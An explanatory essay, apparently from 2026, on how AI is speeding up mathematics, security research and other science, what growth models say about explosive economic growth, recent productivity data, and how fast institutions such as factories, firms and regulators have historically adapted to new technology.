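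The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Kai Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026), but checking it took only a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step.

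Claude's failure came less than fifteen weeks before the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week beforehand, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. In fields where a computer can check the answer, a failed attempt appears to be weak evidence that success is years away. This doesn't apply to drugs, because a failed trial takes years to repeat however much the AI has improved in the meantime.

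### Proteins and weather

Protein design is in between, because a computer can propose a protein in minutes but a laboratory has to make and test it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work that might have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. AI systems can also design new proteins meant to attach to a chosen target.

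Suppose 11% of the proteins an AI system designs bind their targets in the laboratory. If each design has the same independent chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, and testing 40 raises this to 99%. Laboratories routinely test that many at once, so finding a protein that binds would no longer be a bottleneck, and raising the rate to 50% would save materials but hardly any time. The remaining work is slower. A protein that binds its target may still break down in the blood, provoke the immune system or have no effect on the disease.

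Weather forecasters have a different advantage, decades of weather records on which they can test their models. Checking a new five-day forecast takes five days, but developers can test a model on thousands of forecasts for past dates in an afternoon. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, learned from 39 years of these records. It beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

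Old data could shorten the wait for results in other sciences too, but few have records as complete as those of the weather. Hospitals have treated millions of people, but they recorded only what seemed useful at the time. Patients who took a drug also usually differed from those who didn't, so a difference in their outcomes may not be due to the drug. Weather records don't have that problem, because forecasters don't affect the weather.

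### Has discovery sped up?

Famous results don't show whether discovery as a whole has accelerated. For METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in long-running counts of discoveries. They found a sharp acceleration in computer security, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms.

For security, they counted newly reported vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit:

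| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by late June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August |

AI clearly contributed to the rise in OpenSSL, where the researchers could confirm that it found 18 of the 39 vulnerabilities. Its contribution at Microsoft is harder to determine, since only about 1% of the reports mention AI. Some of the increase may come from people spending more on the search for vulnerabilities, with or without AI. The more serious categories also grew less. According to the security company VulnCheck, reports of vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. That gap may narrow, because exploitation can lag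 discovery by months or years.

In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush looked at several famous lists of open problems and found that AI had helped to solve three of the problems in 2026. They called this weak evidence of acceleration, because the lists are short and solutions are rare. Six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, were still open then. By the end of November, AI had solved two of those six, the Riemann hypothesis and the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported in September that OpenAI's model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. In the 26 years since the list appeared, people working without AI had solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. The study's cautious verdict on mathematics was reasonable in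 August, but it is now out of date.

The result for algorithms is the most surprising. Improving algorithms is the standard example of a narrow capability, but none of the seven records examined showed a clear change of pace. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Only one change to its main code has been credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. AI did set a speed record for training a small image-recognition model, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of similar size before.

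Cunningham and Rush call this somewhat of a puzzle and suggest several explanations. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, which would fit METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. People may have spent much more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to speed up chess programs. Or AI may be worse at this sort of problem. Stockfish's developers have been tuning it for over a decade, so there may be little left to improve, whereas old software is full of mistakes that nobody has looked for. The public records can't show which explanation is right.

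### More papers and less understanding

Counting papers is easier than counting discoveries but less informative. Cunningham and Rush found that mathematicians posted 377 new combinatorics papers to an online archive in January 2026 and 743 in July. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, downloaded many papers from the same archive and found that they contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that the theorems had no fewer errors than in 2022. Authors were producing more papers each, but mostly because papers had more coauthors. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, where more and more of them were about language models.

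Brand's analysis dates from June, before the largest results in mathematics, and it can't measure how good an idea is. In *Nature*, Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues reported another possible drawback of AI after studying 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, but research that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. This could benefit individual scientists but harm science as a whole, because a new field usually begins with very little data. Most of the papers predate language models, however, and scientists who adopted AI early may have been more productive anyway.

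The best-known evidence that AI speeds up laboratory science is no longer credible. A paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. MIT has since said the paper "should be withdrawn from public discourse", according to a notice quoted in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* AI may still help in laboratories, but there is now no good measurement of whether it does.

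In mathematics, the results are certainly correct, but it is unclear whether anyone understands them. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for human readers. That version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A mathematician reading twenty pages a day would need 34 years to finish it.

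An unreadable proof can still be useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". All of them became unconditional at once, without anyone having to understand the new proof. But mathematicians usually also value a proof for its methods, which they can use on other problems. Yates suggests that AI may end the shortage of proofs, and explaining them could then become the slow part.

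How long that takes will vary. In October, an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and human experts worked out how the proof goes. One of them called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI describes its own manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. AI could help by finding shorter proofs and answering questions about them. If the next AI system can use the methods in a 17-million-line proof directly, progress in mathematics may not depend on people understanding the proof, although they would then have to rely on proof checkers to know that the results are correct.

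## From faster research to faster economic growth

Proving a famous theorem does almost nothing for economic growth by itself, because growth statistics count what people produce and sell, and nobody sells theorems. For AI to speed up growth, it has to help people make food, houses and medicines, or make them itself. Even small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal over a few decades:

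| Growth per year | Time to double | Size of the economy after 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times |

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. A century at that rate makes people 7.2 times as rich. Achieving the same gain in a decade would require growth of 22% a year. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, but largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Economists often use "explosive" growth to mean 30% a year or more.

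AI could speed up growth by raising the rate of invention, or by replacing labour, so that output can be reinvested in more machines that do more work.

### Machines that buy more machines

A company that keeps buying machines for the same number of workers gains less from each one, because eventually the workers have no time to use the extra ones. If machines could do all the work themselves, this limit would disappear. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and part of that output would pay for more machines.

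How fast the economy would grow under full automation depends on how much the machines produce per dollar of capital. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the economy has $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, that it invests 20% of its output, and that 5% of its capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 8% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 3%. If machines did all the work but produced no more per dollar of capital than the economy does now, output would also grow by 3% a year, so full automation alone would not make growth explosive.

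If each dollar of machinery produced twice as much, the same investment rate would give 11% growth. For 30% growth, machines would have to be about 4.4 times as productive. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that if everything is automated and the machines keep improving, the growth rate rises without limit. It stays finite at every date, and they call this a "Type I" explosion.

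### When research and investment reinforce each other

Better machines require research, and ideas seem to get harder to find much faster across the whole economy than in AI software. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and β at 3 in Jones's equation, based on the findings of Bloom and colleagues. Each 1% improvement in technology then requires 3% more research effort, so research effort would have to grow by 30% a year for technology to improve by 10% a year.

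AI could supply that growth for a while, but the growth can continue only if the results of the research support more research. Aghion and colleagues work out the conditions for this, assuming that people and machines can replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Let *a* be the share of production work that machines do, and *b* their share of research work.

A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. Part of this pays for new machines, which raise output by another *a*%, then *a*²%, and so on. In the long run, the economy has 1/(1−*a*)% more machines, which add *b*/(1−*a*)% to research. With a constant number of people, growth becomes explosive if this is more than the extra research that the next improvement needs, or in other words if

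*b* / (β(1−*a*)) > 1

This can happen without full automation. The explosion is then "Type II", meaning that output becomes infinite at a finite date. In the table below, β is 3, and the first row uses the share of American income that went to owners of capital in 2023 as a rough measure of how much of the work machines do.

| Machines' share of production | Machines' share of research | Strength of the loop |
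| --- | --- | --- |
| 42% | 42% | 0.24 |
| 42% | 100% | 0.57 |
| 75% | 75% | 1 |
| 90% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 3 |

In this model, automating 90% of production would be enough even if research stayed as it is, but automating all research would not, because *a* determines how many new machines each improvement eventually leads to. With β at 1 instead of 3, automating research alone would give 1.7. People who expect runaway progress in AI research and people who expect the economy to stay much the same could therefore both be right, because β differs between the fields they are talking about.

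These fields also affect each other. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Their model also includes the feedback through investment.

In a network, one strong link can make up for a weak one. Suppose software and chip design help only each other. If 1% better software eventually leads to 2% better chips, the pair can sustain an acceleration as long as 1% better chips lead to more than 0.5% better software, because the product of the two effects is then above 1. In larger networks, the combined feedback also has to exceed a threshold, and estimating that feedback requires a number for every link. Economists have reasonable estimates for few links, so a calibration of the whole network is much less certain than the condition itself.

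### Why infinite software adds 2%

The main objection is that machines may not replace people as easily as this assumes. Suppose a hospital spends half its budget on paperwork and half on nursing. If AI makes the paperwork ten times cheaper, the hospital's costs fall by 45%, and nursing makes up 91% of what is left. Making the paperwork ten times cheaper again cuts the remaining costs by only 8%.

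Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The work that improves fastest becomes so cheap that people spend little on it, while the work that hardly improves takes up a growing share of spending and holds back overall growth. Charles Jones emphasises these slow-improving tasks, which he calls "weak links". The main example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) is the desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones shows that computing has stayed below 5% of American output since 1985, because prices fell so quickly as its use spread.

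Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive while nothing else changed. If the tasks make up a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

| What machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
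| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for most of their results. They take half of all paid work as a rough stand-in for everything a person could do remotely on a computer, and automating it would raise output by less than a fifth. (They print 18%, but the formula gives 19%.)

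That figure assumes that the accountants and programmers whose work the machines take over don't do anything else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, brought along the equipment they had been using, and did as well as the people already there, output would rise by 78% instead of 19%. An accountant won't be as good at rewiring a house as an electrician, at least in the first few years, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. The calculation also covers only a one-time gain and doesn't include any new inventions that the infinitely productive machines come up with.

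### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti built a long-run model that includes both weak links and inventions, in which automation and new ideas each lead to more of the other. They first measured how much automation had contributed to past growth, and found that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. Machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster at their tasks than people do at theirs, so the benefit comes from moving more tasks to machines.

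They then ran the model forward under two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and almost reaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May have a newer version of the fast scenario, with growth of 13% in 2040. He concludes from the results that growth could explode, but slowly.

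If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. But in the slow scenario, for about 75 years, people couldn't tell from the growth rate whether they were in this economy or one that automates everything.

The historical measurements have a serious weakness, because no statistical agency records which tasks machines took over in which year. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the evidence that automation has driven past growth. Their paper is also preliminary, and its results have changed considerably. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey,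 2026) quotes an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be noticeable only after 2100.

Nearly complete automation doesn't guarantee fast growth either. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so people end up doing almost no tasks. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

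### What if the last tasks go too?

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that AI will automate the remaining tasks earlier than Jones assumes. A combine harvester can thresh grain but can't learn to drive a taxi, so in the past each weak link needed its own invention. A general AI system that learned new jobs as people do could take over many weak links at about the same time.

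If that happened, most of the gains would come near the end. In the formula above, with σ at 0.3, automating 90% of the economy makes output 2.7 times as large, and automating 99% makes it 7.2 times as large. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds more output than automating the first 90%. For the same reason, an economy with only a few weak links left could grow very quickly once it found a way to remove them.

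How soon this could happen depends on what the last tasks are. Jones and Tonetti's examples include calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Some of these need robots with good hands, which have to be built. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. A driverless car first completed a long desert course in 2005, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. But engineers developed those cars without AI that could do much of the engineering.

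Other tasks may stay human because customers want them to. Many people would rather watch a football match between humans than a better one between robots. If everything else became nearly free, people might spend most of their income on sport, live music and human company. Measured growth could then be quite slow, as this version of the weak-links argument predicts, even if anyone could have as many houses and medicines as they liked. The growth statistics would understate how much life had changed.

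Land and raw materials would also remain scarce, as Conversable Economist points out. AI can't remove these weak links by learning to do a job. It could only find ways to use less land and fewer raw materials.

### From a tenth of a point to 30%

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect, 4.6%, by an average cost saving of 14.4%. Both numbers reflected what AI could do at the time. The savings figure came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write letters or answer customers' questions. AI now writes most of the code at a leading AI company, so these inputs are hard to defend for the rest of the decade. If AI affected 40% of all work and cut its cost by 30% on average, the same method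 would give a gain of 12%, or about 1.1 points a year.

Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices soon after his paper came out and made a milder correction, to 0.7 points a year. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues note in *Firm Data on AI* (2026) that Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs had already forecast 1.5 points a year in 2023.

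| Forecast | Effect on growth | What the number depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year for ten years | AI does little work and saves little on it |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year for ten years | Similar method with more generous inputs |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5 points a year for ten years | AI takes over much of office work |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow scenario | 0.5 points by 2075 | Automation continues at its historical pace |
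| Jones, fast scenario | 11 points by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 28 points by 2040 | AI soon removes the remaining weak links |

The first three forecasts differ mostly in how much work AI takes over and how much it saves. Those differences can explain a gap between 0.1 and 1.5 points, but no plausible savings on existing work could produce growth of 30% a year for long. If AI cut the cost of everything by 90%, output would rise tenfold. That is about nine years of growth at 30%, after which growth would return to normal.

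Forecasts above a few percentage points therefore rely on feedback, in which extra output funds more machines and more research. Jones and Tonetti count Epoch AI's 2025 work among the models in which growth can explode once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Their own model includes the same feedback, yet in one scenario growth stays slow for decades. The remaining disagreement is about how easily machine work can replace human work and how soon machines can do the hardest tasks. Measuring the time a chatbot saves on a task such as writing a letter can't settle either question.

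### Nine in ten executives saw nothing

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. But 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Even if that work would have taken twice as long without AI, and AI did it instantly, they would save only three hours a week. Use on that scale is unlikely to have changed a whole firm's sales. Most of the three years also came before AI agents could finish long tasks by themselves, and the survey ended before the models of 2026 came out.

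The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25% over the same period, or about 0.7% a year. That annual rate is close to Aghion and Bunel's forecast and far below explosive growth. Executives know their own firms, but few can know what AI will be able to do in 2028. The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, which might gain the most because they can organise their work around AI from the beginning.

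Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was "widespread but shallow" at most firms, which mainly paid for subscriptions. The executives reported productivity gains that their firms' revenue didn't yet reflect, probably because the revenue comes later. For instance, a firm that uses AI to design a better product has to pay for the design before it can sell the product.

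### The best quarter since 2020

Official statistics look more encouraging. In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming raised output per hour at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at the same rate while hours worked didn't change.

An annual rate of 4.9% means output per hour rose by about 1.2% in three months. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that these figures are volatile from quarter to quarter. The previous quarter's rate was 2.1%. The third quarter's rate was first estimated at 3.6%, and the revision of 1.3 points was almost as much as Briggs and Kodnani expected AI to add in a year. Total output (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, revised from 3.4%.

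Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable:

| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown clearly faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. The improvement can't all be due to AI, because the period began three years before ChatGPT. Growth over the latest year was 0.1 points higher than the average since 2019. That difference is smaller than the revision to the latest year's figure, since the first estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

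Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This fits with machines taking over work, but the share had been falling for two decades before AI could have had much effect. Mutikani suggests the jump in productivity may explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while output grew quickly, but that explanation would hold whether or not AI caused the jump.

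AI companies' spending affects these statistics before the use of AI does. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards GDP at once, even if the building then stands empty. Imported chips don't add to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. An investment boom can still raise growth for several years without making anybody outside the AI industry more productive. When the boom ends, growth falls unless the data centres have begun to raise productivity.

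Revenue is better evidence that AI is paying off, because it comes from customers who think AI is worth the price. But it doesn't measure what AI adds to the economy. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and saves $5 million, the AI company's revenue leaves out most of the benefit. If the firm buys AI only because its competitors did, there may be no benefit at all. Revenue also has to be very large to matter for growth. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so AI companies would need over $300 billion in annual sales to make up 1% of it. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm had invested little in new equipment to go with its AI subscriptions, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology.

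### Too early to tell

The same problem arose with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, in a line quoted by Fortune, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, after firms had spent years reorganising their work, but it slowed again about ten years later. This precedent suggests that a delay is normal, but it doesn't support an explosion in growth, since computers improved enormously while long-run growth stayed near 2%. Jones mentions a pessimistic reading of this history in which inventions such as electricity and computers only kept growth from slowing, and AI does the same.

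Fast growth from a small base is also hard to see at first. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to economic growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. It adds 0.2 points next year and 0.4 the year after, which is still easy to miss among revisions to the growth data. Seven years from now, it adds almost 13 points. Yet for the first two years, the data would look nearly the same as if the contribution had stayed at 0.1 points.

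GDP may also leave out some of the most valuable results. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than higher output. If AI research gave the average person twenty more healthy years, GDP would include what they paid for the treatment and what they produced in the extra time, but not what the years were worth to them. A cheap cure could lower health care spending.

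Small early effects are not evidence for a later explosion, but growth statistics can rule out some forecasts. In Jones's fast scenario, income per person grows by 4.7% a year at the start and 7.3% by 2030. The American economy isn't on that path yet, and several more years of growth near 2% would be strong evidence against the scenario. They would be almost no evidence for or against the slow scenario, where growth is expected to stay below 2.5% until the 2070s whether or not machines eventually take over every task.

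## How fast institutions change, and the danger when AI outpaces them

A hospital can subscribe to an AI system in an afternoon. To benefit much from it, the hospital may have to change who reads a scan first, who answers for mistakes and how many beds it keeps free. Doctors, insurers and regulators all have a say in those changes. People have to invent a technology, adopt it and then reorganise their work around it before it changes much, and self-amplifying AI directly speeds up only the invention.

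### Forty years of electric motors

In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The figure comes from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, summarised on the website *The Dynamo & the Computer*. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, the share had reached about 78%, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

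The productivity gains took even longer to arrive than the motors. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so it wasn't caused by a few lucky inventions.

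In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and built thick walls to support the weight. The first electric factories mostly kept this arrangement, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light, single-storey buildings, and a fault in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

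Owners had good reasons to wait. Tearing down a steam mill with twenty good years left made no sense for a modest saving, so electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and metal goods, which needed new buildings anyway. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, one building at a time. For a while the motors made productivity look worse, because firms that added them kept the old shafts and engines and so had more capital for the same output.

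In David's figures, the spread of electric motors accounts statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s. Employers also had a strong reason to use labour better, because after mass immigration from Europe ended, the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier.

In *Computer and Dynamo*, David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. He also warned that the comparison has limits. One discouraging difference is that owners eventually have to replace worn-out factories, but nothing ever forces a company to redesign its records and approval procedures, which don't wear out.

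### Are the delays getting shorter?

New technologies reach people sooner than they used to. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found in 2010 that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. But a technology can arrive quickly and still take a long time to have much effect. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how heavily they use them has widened.

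Generative AI seems to fit this pattern. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used it. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this comparison because a computer cost a lot of money and a chatbot can be free. They add that AI took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours. If the users were typical workers with a 40-hour week, they spent between half an hour and three and a half hours a week using AI.

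More recent figures also show wide but light use. Around the end of 2025, most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI, but their executives spent little time on it. At Anthropic, by contrast, Claude took over most of the code-writing in less than two years, while electric motors needed about thirty years to take over most of the work of driving factory machines. But Anthropic's staff know the tool unusually well and can test code as soon as it is finished, and few workplaces have both of these advantages.

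### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three stages, in which methods improve, companies build products with them, and people use those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title give programming as an example. The method is a language model, the product is an AI code editor, and early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves. Each stage has its own speed limit. The argument is meant to hold however fast the methods improve, so an intelligence explosion in a laboratory would not refute it.

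Safety is one limit on how fast institutions adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Caution about newer methods is often justified. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system had done well in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

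Learning from the real world is slow too. In a few hours, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, since better cars can drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data. But developing them has taken more than two decades, because developers couldn't speed up the learning by putting a million unreliable cars on the road. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so an AI system may also have to learn it separately at each one.

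This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and roads, but some of its evidence is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, which is no longer true at the leading AI companies. A deeper problem is their view that the speed of progress in methods has little direct bearing on AI's effects, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it finishes training, and a criminal gang can use one to break into computers without retraining staff or waiting for a regulator. If a few organisations can do great harm or gain great power with AI, everyone else gets no protection from adopting it slowly and may be more exposed as a result.

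### Why AI might spread faster

Owners of steam mills had to replace their buildings to electrify, whereas a firm can use AI on the computers it already has. This removes the main delay in electrification and helps explain how AI reached most of the surveyed firms within about three years of ChatGPT's release. But the gains from electrification came from the new factories. Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms had bought AI subscriptions and invested little else, much like a mill that added an electric motor and kept its old shafts. Initial adoption is much cheaper for AI than it was for electricity, but there is little evidence yet that reorganisation is.

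Competition could force firms to reorganise. If one insurer settles claims in an hour and its rivals take a month, the rivals will have to change or lose customers. In 2026 this pressure is clear among AI companies, each of which uses its own models to build the next ones. It has hardly begun to show elsewhere, since most executives in Yotzov's survey had seen no effect on sales per employee. New firms may add pressure, as they did in the industries that first built electric factories, but they need time to grow. Courts, tax offices and most schools have no rivals that could put them out of business.

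AI might also do the reorganising. Electrification was delayed until enough people had learned factory design, but a million copies of an AI system could advise a million firms at once, mapping how each firm works, rewriting its procedures and training its staff. An administrative office would benefit immediately from this help. Suppose a licensing agency can handle 100 applications a year and AI raises the number it receives from 100 to 300. After three years it has a backlog of 600, or six years' work. If AI also doubles the agency's capacity, the backlog is 300, or a year and a half's work.

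The best evidence that this can work comes from AI research, where Claude already leads part of Anthropic's work under human supervision. An AI system that can run a research project could presumably process a planning application. But the agency also needs someone with the authority to approve it, and that person may be reluctant to sign what an AI has written, because officials get blamed for approving bad applications but rarely for delaying good ones.

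### From five weeks to thirteen years

Institutions don't all move at one speed, and the same kind of institution can be quick in one case and very slow in another:

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses in share trading | A sudden market crash in May 2010 | American regulators approve the first pauses for individual shares in June 2010 | Five weeks |
| California's law on AI transparency | Introduced in January 2025 | Signed in September 2025 | Under nine months |
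| The EU's AI Act | Proposed in April 2021 | The European Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models from August 2026 | Five years and three months |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Governments agree in 2013 to hold talks | Governments agree in November 2026 to start drafting rules | 13 years |

Regulators could act quickly after the 2010 crash because everyone had seen the damage, the remedy was simple and they already had the authority to impose it. California's legislature had already had much of the debate the year before, over a stricter AI bill that the governor vetoed.

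The AI Act shows how far AI can advance while a law is still being written and phased in. The Commission proposed it nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk uses, then due in August 2026, by up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the computing power needed for a given level of capability fell more than 300-fold between the Act's original proposal and the first possible fines.

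The UN talks in Geneva have so far produced only an agreement to draft rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to write them, and governments haven't decided whether they will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so one government can hold up all the others. Faster drafting wouldn't have saved many of those thirteen years, because the governments disagreed about what they wanted.

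Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an "amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He worries that rules for AI itself may come too late to prevent harm, while rules for its products may hold back the benefits. Drug regulators, for example, assume that most new drugs don't work and many are unsafe. If AI produced far more drugs and much better ones, regulators would still treat them with the same suspicion. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept simulations in place of some tests, rather than start debating it after the simulations work.

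### Which delays are worth keeping

Suppose a permit for a power line takes 24 months. The file sits on someone's desk for 14 months, and officials spend 4 months analysing it. Residents then have 3 months to comment and another 3 to appeal. AI could remove most of the first 18 months without anyone losing anything. Removing all 18 would make the process four times as fast. To go any faster, the government would have to give residents less time to find out about the power line, talk to their neighbours and object.

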